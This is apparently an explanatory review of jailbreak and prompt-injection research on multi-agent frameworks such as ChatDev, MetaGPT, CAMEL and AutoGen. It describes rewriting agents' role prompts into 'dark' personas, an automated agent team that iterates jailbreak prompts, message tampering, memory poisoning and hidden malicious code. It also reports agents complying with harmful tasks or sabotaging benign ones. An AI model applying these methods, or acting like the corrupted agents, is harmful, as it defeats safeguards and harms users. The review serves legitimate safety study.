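# Jailbreak attacks on multi-agent frameworks such as AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT

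## What a multi-agent framework is and what a jailbreak defeats

A multi-agent framework is software that runs several copies of a language model, gives each one a different job, and passes messages between them. One copy might plan the work, another write the code, and another look for mistakes. AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, all from 2023, are well-known early examples. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce or do something its safety training would have it refuse. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have reported that models that refuse a harmful request in a chat window refuse it less often inside a multi-agent framework. It is less clear how much of that comes from having several agents and how much from the tools, memory and unusual prompts that come with them. To answer that, we need to know fairly exactly what these systems pass around.

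### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. At that stage it will continue a recipe for soup or a recipe for poison. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, with refusals of harmful requests among the answers that score well. This gives the model a tendency to refuse that is spread across its numerical weights, but no list of banned topics to look up. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to agents, explains that the model and the input together determine the odds of each possible output. The odds of a refusal can therefore change when the same request appears in different surroundings.

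Developers also add a system prompt and filters around the model. The system prompt is text that the developer sets and the model receives before any conversation. Developers can use it to limit the model to cooking questions, for example, or to have it decline medical ones. Filters are separate checks, often smaller models, that scan the main model's inputs and outputs. "Safeguard" here means the trained refusals together with any filters.

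Role-play is the familiar jailbreak in a chat window. A user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, or to write a scene in which an expert explains the forbidden thing to an apprentice. The request stays the same, but the model's persona (the character it acts as) is no longer the polite default assistant. Role-play is one of many techniques, and *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences from the literature since 2022. It reports that current models resist plainly harmful requests much better than the models researchers used to develop most of those attacks, but that carefully built prompts still get through. Its experiments used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems of late 2026.

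Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but they define success differently. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others count only replies that would help someone do harm. The two definitions can give very different rates for the same attack.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as data, such as a web page or a file. Suppose an assistant is asked to summarise a page that contains a line telling it to recommend a certain brand of headphones. If the summary recommends them, the injection has worked, but it hasn't bypassed a refusal, since the model would have praised headphones for anyone who asked. A user who types a role-play prompt into a chat window to get past a model's refusals is attempting a jailbreak without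 prompt injection, because nothing is hidden in any data.

Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy and brings about something prohibited. They also separate where hostile text enters from what the attacker wants it to achieve. This seems the clearest way to distinguish the two terms, since one attack can be both an injection, which is a route into the model, and a jailbreak, which is a result.

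An attack on a multi-agent framework is often both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, because one agent's output is another agent's input. For example, a line planted in a file might lead the first agent to write a harmful instruction in its message to the second. The injection has then succeeded against the first agent, and the second faces an attempted jailbreak from an agent whose messages it normally acts on. Whether the second agent treats the message as an instruction or as data depends partly on how the framework labels it.

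### Five frameworks

In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a role, a memory of the conversation and often tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The role prompt is the part of the system prompt that sets the agent's job or character. The frameworks differ mostly in when each agent sends messages and what it reads.

The simplest arrangement, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), pairs an "AI user", which gives instructions, with an "AI assistant", which carries them out. A human supplies an idea, such as a trading bot, and two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. Another agent turns the idea into a specific task, and the pair can then work without the human, taking turns until the AI user decides the task is done. If *M(t)* is all the instructions and solutions up to step *t*, the AI user's next instruction is *I(t+1) = U(M(t))*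 and the assistant's answer is *S(t+1) = A(M(t), I(t+1))*. The new instruction and solution are added to the history, so both agents read everything. The assistant's role prompt tells it to decline instructions on moral or legal grounds, but also tells it never to forget the task and that the two agents share an interest in completing it.

AutoGen is more of a construction kit. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that can each have a model, a human, a set of tools or a mixture behind them. The standard pair is an assistant that writes code and a "user proxy" that stands in for the person. The proxy passes on whatever the human types. If the human types nothing, it runs the code in the assistant's message and sends back the result. Every agent replies automatically to each message it receives until a stopping condition applies. In bigger groups, a manager picks the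 next speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to the rest, so again every agent reads everything. The manager does part of the work of an orchestrator, the agent that divides up a job and decides which agent acts next.

*MetaGPT* (2023) borrows the standard operating procedures of software companies. A product manager agent breaks down the requirements, an architect agent designs the system, engineers write the parts and a tester checks them. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a survey of agent communication, notes that these agents exchange structured messages instead of conversing freely. An engineer agent therefore receives something that looks like a specification.

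ChatDev is another simulated company, with a chief executive, a technology chief and programmers. It works in four phases (designing, coding, testing and documenting), and *Think-on-Process* (2024) describes how each phase is divided into small chats. In each chat, one agent instructs and the other assists, though the assistant may briefly swap roles to ask for a missing detail. According to *ChatDev* (2023), only the solution from each phase passes to the next. Hostile wording in an early chat would therefore reach agents in later phases only if it survived in that solution.

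AutoGPT fits the multi-agent label less clearly than AutoGen and MetaGPT do. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* calls it a multi-agent framework, dates its release to 30 March 2023, and credits it to Toran Bruce Richards. Wu and colleagues class it as a single agent with many tools and no support for collaboration between agents. The second description seems right for the original program, so a successful attack on that version is evidence about models with tools and loops, not about agents influencing each other.

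### What has become of them

Several versions that researchers attacked in early experiments are now legacy software. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reported that Microsoft introduced a successor to AutoGen, the Agent Framework, in October 2025 and moved AutoGen into maintenance, with bug fixes and security patches but no new features. According to the notice on the code page for Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the company now leaves the project to its community. Microsoft (2026) declared the successor ready for production on 3 April 2026. The Agent Framework keeps AutoGen's group chat and also has patterns in which agents work in sequence, work in parallel or hand a task over.

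ChatDev has expanded beyond software development. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes version 2.0, from January 2026, as a zero-code system for arranging agents on all sorts of tasks. The original simulated software company remains in a separate branch of the code. DeepWisdom, the Chinese company behind MetaGPT, built a commercial product called MGX on the same role-based design and renamed it Atoms in January 2026, according to KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms*. The Star's *Ant-backed Chinese AI agent developer DeepWisdom aims to help solo entrepreneurs* (2026) reports the company's claim of 500,000 registered users in the product's first month. AutoGPT has grown into a platform for building agents, and its mid-2026 changelog shows active development (AutoGPT, 2026).

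Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which report back to an orchestrator. Microsoft's framework can also include Claude Code as one agent in a larger team.

### One question through three agents

A harmless example in the AutoGen paper shows where a jailbreak could get in. A company that supplies coffee roasteries has a system of three agents named Commander, Writer and Safeguard, the last of which checks code. An employee asks what would happen if the company stopped shipping from one supplier to one roastery.

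The Commander passes the question to the Writer, which writes code to work out the answer and sends the code back. The Commander then sends the code to the Safeguard to check whether it is safe to run. If the Safeguard clears it, the Commander runs it and sends the result to the Writer to interpret. The Writer replies that the total cost would go up by 10.5%, and the Commander passes this answer to the member of staff. If the Safeguard rejects the code, it goes back to the Writer with an explanation, and the loop can repeat until the question has an answer or time runs out.

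Even when nothing goes wrong, agents in this system read five texts before the person sees a reply: the question, the Writer's code, the Safeguard's verdict, the code's output and the Writer's interpretation of that output. An attacker's words could appear in any of these texts or in any agent's standing instructions. The published example has no shared memory, so the table covers a hypothetical version in which the company has added a store of past questions and answers.

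| Where text enters | In the coffee example | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The question to the Commander | An account, or any other way to type into the product |
| Role prompts | The instructions that make one agent the Writer and another the Safeguard | Control of the configuration, as the developer, as an intruder in the developer's files, or as the author of a template the developer copied |
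| Inter-agent messages | The Writer's code; the Safeguard's verdict | Control of one agent or of the channel between agents, or else text further upstream that an agent will repeat |
| Shared memory | The store of past questions and answers | Write access to the store, or just the ability to ask questions that the system saves |
| Tool results | The output of the code, including anything it reads from a supplier's file | The ability to edit a file, page or database that a tool reads; no account with the company |

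Role prompts are the hardest part for an attacker to change. The standard attacker in Mia and colleagues controls user input and outside content but cannot change trusted system prompts, so an experiment that rewrites role prompts gives its attacker more access. This barrier may be weaker in some products. CAMEL's templates insert the task and role names directly into both agents' system prompts, and an ordinary user supplies the idea and the roles. In ChatDev 2.0, users define the agents themselves.

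An attacker can plant records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites one such attack, MINJA, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures how often records were planted, not how much harm they caused afterwards. A planted record can also take effect much later, in an unrelated session.

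When all the agents run on one company's servers, an attacker can't easily reach the messages between them directly. It is easier to get one agent to pass on the attacker's text, and Chu warns that a single compromised sub-agent can spread hostile instructions because the other agents trust it. But splitting up the work can also help. Wu and colleagues compared the separate Safeguard with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe code caught. The separate Safeguard raised the score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo. Those models are from 2023, and spotting unsafe code is easier than resisting text aimed at the Safeguard itself. The Safeguard has to read the Writer's code to check it, so a comment hidden in that code reaches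 it too.

A filter at the outer edge of this system checks only the question and the final answer. Mia and colleagues found that planning, memory and tool use can remain unsafe even when a filter catches the final response. They therefore distinguish a jailbreak of the final response from unsafe behaviour in an intermediate component. In the coffee example, code that deletes the company's records would do its damage when the Commander ran it, even if the closing message to the member of staff were innocent. Microsoft's new framework lets developers put content filters at every stage, but they have to add the filters themselves.

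## Rewriting the agents' roles: the Evil Geniuses experiments

In *Evil Geniuses*, one of the first sets of experiments on multi-agent frameworks, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker full control of the role prompts, which are the hardest part of a framework for an outsider to change. They rewrote the role prompts of CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, then asked the altered systems harmful questions. They concluded that agents are easier to jailbreak than the models inside them, and that jailbreaking one agent tends to jailbreak the others. With GPT-3.5, the share of questions that got a complete harmful answer rose from 15.28% for the model alone to 40.28% in ChatDev. That rise is probably real, but much of it seems to come from ChatDev giving fuller answers rather than from the model refusing less.

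### What the attacker changes

Tian and colleagues describe the attack with an assistant and a user agent like CAMEL's, whose shared conversation *M(t)* grows at each step by a message from each:

*M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {A(t+1), U(t+1)}*

Here *A(t+1)* is the assistant's new message and *U(t+1)* is the user agent's. The attacker then swaps the assistant's system prompt for a harmful one, and the rule becomes:

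*Mₕ(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {Aₕ(t+1), U(t+1)}*

The *h* stands for harmful. Only the assistant has new instructions. The earlier conversation can be entirely harmless and the user agent can keep its original prompt, but both agents read the harmful reply from the next step onwards. Since the odds of a refusal depend on the whole input, the user agent's odds of refusing can change too. The rule only describes how text accumulates, so the experiments have to test whether the user agent will go along with what it reads.

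The harmful prompt must also leave the agent able to do its job. If a programmer agent stops writing code, the pipeline breaks and the attacker gets nothing. Tian and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that made an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests while still performing its role.

Evil Geniuses rewrote the agents' roles at two levels. ChatDev has one text that describes the company as a whole and separate texts for individual roles, such as the chief executive and the programmer. A system-level attack rewrites the company description to tell all the agents that they work for a firm that answers any request. An agent-level attack rewrites the character of an individual agent. Later experimenters did something similar by giving agents dark personality traits.

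### Agents that write the prompts

Tian and colleagues wrote the first attacks by hand. They took a familiar chatbot persona, a character with no rules who never refuses, and added it to the company description, adapting the wording to each framework. This was slow, so they also built Evil Geniuses, a team of three agents that produces such prompts automatically.

A writer agent rewrites the original system or role description as a "dark" role-play that keeps the original job. A reviewer agent judges whether the result still works as a role, answering only true or false. A tester agent then sends the new prompt to the target together with a harmful question. If the target doesn't refuse, the attack counts as successful and the team outputs the prompt. Otherwise, the writer gets the results and tries again until an attempt succeeds or the process reaches a set limit.

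Tian and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, using AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Repetition raised the non-refusal rate from 45.96% to 88.65% for system-level prompts and from 39.62% to 97.50% for agent-level prompts. In ChatDev, removing members from the full team cut the non-refusal rate from 93.06% to as little as 40.28%.

The tester accepts any prompt that avoids a refusal, even if the answer is vague or useless, so the team may settle on prompts that don't produce dangerous answers.

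### Fewer refusals or fuller answers?

Tian and colleagues report three attack success rates. The non-rejection rate counts every answer that doesn't explicitly reject the question. Partial harmfulness requires some details of the harmful behaviour, and full harmfulness requires complete details. A conversation counted as a failure if the attack hadn't succeeded within five steps.

Besides AdvBench, *Evil Geniuses* uses a smaller dataset of its own, with repetitive questions removed and new ones added. The paper's appendix lists twelve categories of five to ten questions each, for a total of 72. The published percentages fit that total, since 15.28% is 11 questions out of 72 and 40.28% is 29. The table gives the results for the handwritten attack, with question counts calculated from the percentages.

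| System | Not refused | At least partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 88.89% (64) | 41.67% (30) | 15.28% (11) |
| CAMEL with GPT-3.5 | 94.44% (68) | 34.72% (25) | 29.17% (21) |
| MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 | 98.61% (71) | 47.22% (34) | 31.94% (23) |
| ChatDev with GPT-3.5 | 98.61% (71) | 51.38% (37) | 40.28% (29) |
| GPT-4 alone | 61.11% (44) | 30.55% (22) | 20.83% (15) |
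| ChatDev with GPT-4 | 87.50% (63) | 43.06% (31) | 38.89% (28) |

The handwritten persona alone got GPT-3.5 to answer 64 of the 72 questions, so few refusals remained, and ChatDev added only seven more answers. Complete harmful answers rose more, from 11 with GPT-3.5 alone to 29 in ChatDev. As a share of the questions that the system didn't refuse, they went from 17% (11 of 64) to 41% (29 of 71). ChatDev seems to be better at finishing a job. Its agents plan, write code, check it and document it, and they'd presumably give a fuller answer to a harmless question too. Tian and colleagues say that collaboration improves the quality of the responses.

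"Evil Geniuses" states that both kinds of harm were higher in the agent systems than in GPT-3.5 alone. This is true of MetaGPT and ChatDev but not of CAMEL, which gave a higher number of complete harmful answers than GPT-3.5 but fewer answers with at least some harmful detail (25 against 30).

GPT-4 is better evidence about refusal because it still refused 28 questions when it worked alone. It refused nine in ChatDev, and on AdvBench its non-refusal rate rose from 56.15% to 81.92%. But Tian and colleagues found that when GPT-4 worked alone, a content filter had replaced most of the missing answers with a notice. ChatDev's programs and documents often got past that filter, so part of the rise may have come from putting the same material in a form the filter didn't recognise. That still defeats a safeguard, but it needn't mean that the agents had persuaded each other not to refuse.

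The number of attempts matters as well. Tian and colleagues suggest that agents are more vulnerable partly because a conversation between them gives the attack several chances. Suppose GPT-3.5 alone has a 15.28% chance of giving a complete harmful answer each time, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is:

*1 − (1 − 0.1528)³ ≈ 0.39*

That is almost exactly ChatDev's 40.28%. Real attempts at the same question aren't independent, so three tries would probably gain less than this. Still, letting the lone model try several times and counting its best answer would have been useful.

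*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) illustrates how much results can depend on the way harmful responses are counted. It compares models with and without a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. It measures both the average success rate over three runs and the share of requests for which at least one of three responses was harmful. In one comparison, the harness raised harmful compliance by 48.7 percentage points on one measure and by 70 on the other.

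### How uncertain is a difference of 25 points?

With 72 questions, chance could account for some of the gap. The difference in full harmfulness between ChatDev and GPT-3.5 alone is 18 questions, or 25 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

*√[(0.1528 × 0.8472 + 0.4028 × 0.5972) / 72] ≈ 0.072*

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 11 to 39 points. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives a difference of 18 points and an interval from about 3 to 33. Both intervals exclude zero, but neither gives a very precise estimate of the size of the effect.

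These intervals are rough. Both systems answered the same questions, so a proper test would compare them question by question, which would probably narrow the intervals. But the intervals account only for chance in which questions were in the set. They leave out mistakes in judging what counts as a complete answer, and the possibility that slightly different wording would have given different results. The effect of wording could be large, since GPT-3.5 alone and the three frameworks received differently worded prompts.

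### The company and the individual agent

Tian and colleagues found the system-level attack on ChatDev more effective than the agent-level attack. The system-level attack had a full harmfulness rate of 40.28% and a non-refusal rate of 98.61%, compared with 27.78% and 93.06% for the agent-level attack. They suggest that agents in a company with harmful aims take on those aims. This is plausible, but the difference in full harmfulness is only nine questions. The interval for that difference, calculated as before, runs from about −3 to 28 points, so it could be due to chance.

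The system-level figures also look odd. All three success rates match those of the handwritten attack on ChatDev to the second decimal place, although the paper says the automated team produced the system-level attack. The two attacks may have tied, but one set of results may also have ended up in both places, in which case the published comparison is between a handwritten company description and automatically written roles.

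The non-refusal rate varied widely between agents. Rewriting only the chief product officer's role produced a rate of 80.56%, compared with 75.00% for the chief executive, 68.06% for the chief technology officer, 6.94% for the programmer and 0% for the reviewer. By stage of work, the rate was 90.28% for attacks on design, 73.61% for coding, and 0% for testing and documentation.

This is the main evidence for what Tian and colleagues call a domino effect, in which jailbreaking one agent leads to jailbreaks in others. The zeros serve as a control, which the experiment otherwise lacks. The reviewer works near the end, so corrupting it leaves the earlier agents unchanged, and those agents apparently stopped all 72 questions. When only the product officer was corrupted, 58 questions got through. The other agents still had their original instructions, so something about the product officer's messages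 must have got the request past agents that would otherwise have blocked it.

How the jailbreak spread is less clear. Tian and colleagues describe two patterns in the conversations. Sometimes the other agents gradually adopted the corrupted agent's values. At other times they carried out a harmful job that had been split into smaller tasks that didn't look harmful. Only the first pattern closely resembles corruption passing from one agent to the next. In the second, an agent may be as willing to refuse as before but receive no task that it would refuse. The success rates cover both patterns, so they don't show which was more common, and they don't provide a model of how a jailbreak spreads.

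### Does rank matter, or order?

Tian and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to rank. They argue that senior agents direct junior ones and that an agent's influence is directly proportional to its level in the hierarchy. Their results don't quite fit this, because the product officer had more effect than the higher-ranking chief executive. The technology officer also scored higher than the chief executive on full harmfulness, with 13 questions against 12. The clear difference is between the three officers and the two agents below them.

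ChatDev's senior agents also act early, so the effects of rank and order are hard to separate. The early agents decide whether a harmful request goes any further, and a corrupted programmer can do very little if the design team has already rejected it. Tian and colleagues also say that attacks on the last stages fail because earlier stages have already ended the process, which would explain the zeros even if rank had no effect.

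If the pattern depends on order, it should change when no agent has a reason to refuse at the start. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. They did not change the role prompts, but intercepted the messages going to one agent so that an outside model could feed it instructions. The user's request was an ordinary programming task, and the attack succeeded if the finished code contained an extra function that scanned the user's files. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and the ranges in the table cover three sets of tasks.

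| Agent attacked in ChatDev | Tian and colleagues: not refused | Tian and colleagues: fully harmful | He and colleagues: extra function in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 80.56% | 20.83% | 0% |
| Chief executive | 75.00% | 16.67% | 0% |
| Chief technology officer | 68.06% | 18.06% | 45.4–55.9% |
| Programmer | 6.94% | 1.39% | 60.1–69.3% |
| Reviewer | 0% | 0% | – |

The order is almost exactly reversed. He and colleagues attribute the zeros for the chief executive and product officer to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase, which leave those two roles little room to pass on anything else. The technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding.

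Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) returned to rewriting role prompts in *Shadows in the Code* and found much the same. In their tests, users asked for harmless software, such as a body mass index calculator, while the corrupted agents had instructions to hide malicious behaviour in it. With GPT-4o-mini in ChatDev, corrupting the design agents had almost no effect, and corrupting the testing agents had the most. In MetaGPT, the coding agent was the most dangerous to corrupt. So the reversal isn't just a result of He and colleagues tampering with messages instead of roles.

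Together, these experiments suggest that which agents are most dangerous in an attacker's control depends on whether the request is openly harmful. If it is, the attacker needs to control the agents that could refuse it at the start. If the request is innocent and the harm has to survive into the final product, it's better to control the agents that work on that product last.

Speaking order can affect an attack's success even when all agents have equal standing. He and colleagues also ran three-agent discussions in AutoGen in which every agent could read everything and none was in charge. They tried to make the group give wrongly labelled answers to biology questions. Tampering with messages to the second speaker worked 43.9% of the time, and tampering with messages to the third worked 95.3% of the time.

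Hierarchy may even protect a system. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares three arrangements in which some agents make mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent ranked above two others that consulted each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two arrangements. Faulty work differs from a failure to refuse, but these results are some evidence against the idea that hierarchy itself makes a system fragile.

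### Who can rewrite a role prompt?

The attack in *Evil Geniuses* suits someone who runs the framework. ChatDev is open source, so anyone who installs it can edit the company description.

Someone who runs ChatDev could also write a system prompt for the model directly, so it matters whether ChatDev offers them anything the model alone doesn't. The automatically written prompts are not very good evidence that the agents add danger. The agent-level prompts got a non-refusal rate of 97.50% from GPT-3.5 alone and 93.06% from ChatDev. The two figures may come from different sets of questions, because 97.50% of 72 questions isn't a whole number and the figure is identical to the AdvBench result. Even so, these results give no sign that the agents made GPT-3.5 less likely to refuse. GPT-4 alone had a rate of 68.06% in the same comparison.

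An attacker who can only send requests to someone else's product may not need to change the role prompts. Wang and colleagues also tested a malicious user who asked for ordinary software but included instructions for a hidden harmful function, leaving the agents' roles unchanged. An attack succeeded if the software could actually carry out the harmful behaviour, as judged by GPT-4o, which agreed with human judges about 86% of the time. The attack worked in 93% of cases in ChatDev and 45% in MetaGPT. They think MetaGPT did better because it gives the user's request only to the first agent, whereas ChatDev shows it to agents throughout the system. When the agents were malicious and the user was benign, MetaGPT did worse, with attacks succeeding in 84% of cases against ChatDev's 71%. Both frameworks ran the same model, so a framework's measured safety depends heavily on whether the attack comes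 through the user or the agents.

### Does the risk grow with the number of agents?

Tian and colleagues argue that a system made of several language models is more vulnerable than a single model because it has more roles that could fail, it has more exchanges in which to attack it, and one agent's failure can spread to others (the domino effect). CAMEL's pair of agents gave complete harmful answers to 21 questions, MetaGPT's larger team to 23 and ChatDev's to 29, though these differences may not amount to a trend.

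But the three frameworks also differ in how their agents pass messages, in their prompts and in what they produce, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. The gap between CAMEL and ChatDev is also small enough to be noise, with an interval from about −4 to 27 points. Wang and colleagues found that corrupting all the agents was not the most effective attack in any of their three frameworks. They suspect that agents with both an honest task and a secret one run into conflicts, and that accumulated harmful text can trigger refusals later.

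Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, came closer to changing only the number of agents, and they used much newer models. They gave six models 49 hazardous tasks, first alone and then as a pair of copies, one of which could delegate the task to the other. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 14.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-Max, and from 22.5% to 36.7% for GPT-5. It fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed two more tasks than it did alone, and Kimi K2.5 completed two fewer.

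Adding a second agent therefore made some models much more dangerous and one considerably safer. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second agent, because the delegating agent normally also had a system prompt pressuring it to finish the task, and the lone model didn't.

A single before-and-after figure can also hide effects that cancel out. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini complied with 43.3% of openly harmful requests when it received them directly. When an attacker reworded the requests as routine work, compliance rose to 64.4%. Sending the reworded requests through a planning agent brought compliance back to 43.3%, because the planner refused some of them. The *Evil Geniuses* comparison combines at least as many changes, including the wording of the attack, the number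 of attempts and the form of the answer, so its 25-point gap can't be read as the effect of adding agents.

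## Giving agents dark personalities: the PsySafe experiments

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a bad character, whereas Tian and colleagues had told them that they worked for a harmful company. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether each message in the conversation was dangerous. When the agents ran on GPT-3.5, the attack produced at least one dangerous message in nearly every conversation in three of the four frameworks tested. Rounds in which every agent wrote something dangerous were usually much less common, and in longer conversations the agents often went back to refusing. Zhang and colleagues explain these results through the agents' "psychology", which they measured with a personality test. The attack clearly changed what the agents wrote, but the test is less convincing, because a high score may only show that a model followed its instructions.

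### The attack and the personality test

Zhang and colleagues started from six dimensions of human morality: care for others, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, purity and liberty. They described a character with the opposite of each and told the agents to be that character. They combined this description of dark traits with an "inducement instruction" to stay in character in every reply. For openly harmful tasks, they also added a short invented conversation that makes the request look like an ordinary topic of discussion.

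This text can reach the agents through the user input or, as in *Evil Geniuses*, through the role prompts. The agents keep their original jobs either way. The strongest version of the attack uses both, and most of the figures below come from it.

The four frameworks were CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT. In CAMEL, a task specifier rewrote the request before the AI user and AI assistant began work. AutoGen had a planner and an assistant that took turns. Conversations lasted three rounds in CAMEL and AutoGen, and one round in MetaGPT and AutoGPT. Zhang and colleagues counted only the first three of MetaGPT's agents in the results. They treated two steps of AutoGPT's pipeline as separate agents, one that sets goals and one that plans and acts.

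The agents worked on 200 harmless tasks, half of them coding, and 659 dangerous ones in 13 categories. The dangerous tasks included 91 about malware and 70 about fraud, but 124 were in four milder categories: financial advice, health consultation, legal opinion and political lobbying.

The personality test was the Dark Triad Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire covering narcissism (such as wanting admiration), Machiavellianism (such as manipulating people) and psychopathy (such as feeling no remorse). An agent answers each item with "not me", "describes me somewhat" or "definitely me", which score 1, 5 and 9 points, so the total runs from 12 to 108. Agents that hadn't been attacked averaged between 26 and 37, depending on the framework and the tasks. After an attack through both routes, the averages were between 68 and 88.

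For comparison, *Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports average answers from 470 American psychology students that add up to about 45. GPT-3.5's answers with no attack add up to about 64, twice what Zhang and colleagues got from agents running on GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 9 on each item, whereas Zhang and colleagues offered three options, framed the items as hypothetical and asked for reasons. Scores seem to depend a lot on how the test is presented.

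### Two ways to count danger

GPT-3.5 also acted as the judge and labelled each message dangerous or safe. From these labels, Zhang and colleagues calculated two rates. The joint danger rate for round *r* counts only rounds in which every agent writes something dangerous:

*J(r) = (tasks where every message in round r is dangerous) / (all tasks)*

The process danger rate counts a task if any agent writes anything dangerous:

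*P = (tasks where at least one message is dangerous) / (all tasks)*

The formula in the paper's appendix gives a process danger rate for each round, but the results have only one figure per experiment, which presumably covers the whole conversation. Here are five invented conversations between a planner and an assistant, showing which agents write something dangerous in each round.

| Conversation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
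|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| B | Planner | Neither | Neither |
| C | Both | Planner | Neither |
| D | Both | Both | Assistant |
| E | Both | Both | Both |

Both agents write something dangerous in three of the five conversations in round one, two in round two and one in round three, so the joint danger rates are 60%, 40% and 20%. Every conversation except A contains at least one dangerous message, so the process danger rate is 80%. Conversations B and E count equally towards this rate, although B has one dangerous message and E has six.

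We should expect a wide gap between the two rates even if agents don't influence each other. Suppose every message independently has a 30% chance of being dangerous. With two agents and three rounds, joint danger in each round would be 0.3² = 9%, while process danger would be 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%. Adding agents lowers joint danger and raises process danger, and adding rounds also raises process danger. The four frameworks differ in their numbers of agents and rounds, so comparisons between them are rough.

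Neither rate is a good measure of how useful the output would be to someone who wanted to do harm. If the planner writes out complete instructions for a crime and the assistant then refuses, joint danger is zero, but anyone who can read the conversation has the instructions. The judge also decided only whether a message was dangerous, not whether it gave complete details, which the full harmfulness rate in *Evil Geniuses* requires, so a sinister but vague reply could count.

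### Nearly every conversation, but seldom every agent

On dangerous tasks in AutoGen, the attack raised process danger from 31.2% to 97.7%, but raised joint danger in round three only from 0.5% to 7.5%. The 31.2% baseline looks high for a system that nobody had attacked, but some of it may come from requests for legal or financial advice, which GPT-3.5 would often answer anyway.

The other frameworks had higher joint danger on the same tasks. In CAMEL, process danger rose from 16.0% to 96.8%, and joint danger in round three rose from 0.3% to 24.4%. In MetaGPT's single round, process danger rose from 14.7% to 80.8% and joint danger from 2.3% to 33.4%. AutoGPT had the highest joint danger, which rose from 0.2% to 73.6%, while its process danger rose from 3.6% to 95.3%.

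The attack also produced dangerous behavior on harmless tasks. Every attacked AutoGen conversation contained something dangerous, and joint danger in round three reached 41.3%, compared with 28.1% in CAMEL. The single-round figures were 66.8% for AutoGPT and 2.1% for MetaGPT. In one example, the user asked MetaGPT to run user tests to improve social media platforms, and the product manager agent, roughly following the attack text, set out a product that would manipulate its users and encourage harassment. Such an attack is closer to sabotage than to an ordinary jailbreak, because the user wanted nothing harmful and would be one of the victims.

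How well an attack through user input alone works depends on the framework. In AutoGPT, it worked as well on dangerous tasks as using both routes together, with joint danger of 74.1%. In MetaGPT, it produced a dangerous message in only 2.6% of harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this low rate to the way MetaGPT's agents alternate between reasoning and acting, but Wang and colleagues' later explanation, that only the first agent receives the user's request, fits at least as well.

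CAMEL is a useful test of the domino effect Tian and colleagues described. When the attack came through user input, only the task specifier read it directly. With this attack, 94.9% of conversations on harmless tasks contained a dangerous message, but joint danger never exceeded 2.6% in any round. If one corrupted agent reliably corrupted the rest, joint danger should have been much higher.

### When an openly harmful request backfires

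AutoGen's agents were more likely to misbehave together on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues think that an openly dangerous task triggers the model's safety training more than a harmless one does. Every AutoGen agent reads the user's request and so has a chance to refuse it.

Their tests on other models mostly support this. They ran the attack in AutoGen with ten models from 2023, and process danger was lower on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones for all but the two smaller Llama 2 models. For GPT-4 Turbo it was 30.8% on dangerous tasks and 83.3% on harmless ones. For Claude 2 it was 0% and 73.3%, even with an extra jailbreak prompt.

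The pattern doesn't hold in every framework. With GPT-3.5, MetaGPT and AutoGPT both had higher joint danger on dangerous tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation, at least for MetaGPT, because its later agents receive a specification that may not resemble a harmful request. The comparison between the two kinds of task is also confounded, because the attack included the invented conversation only on dangerous tasks.

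Joint danger also tended to fall as conversations went on. On dangerous tasks, it fell over three rounds from 13.6% to 9.4% to 7.5% in AutoGen, and from 32.3% to 26.5% to 24.4% in CAMEL. When the attack on AutoGen came only through user input, it fell from 25.5% to 4.7% in a single round. Zhang and colleagues call this "self-reflection" and think that dangerous material builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers a refusal.

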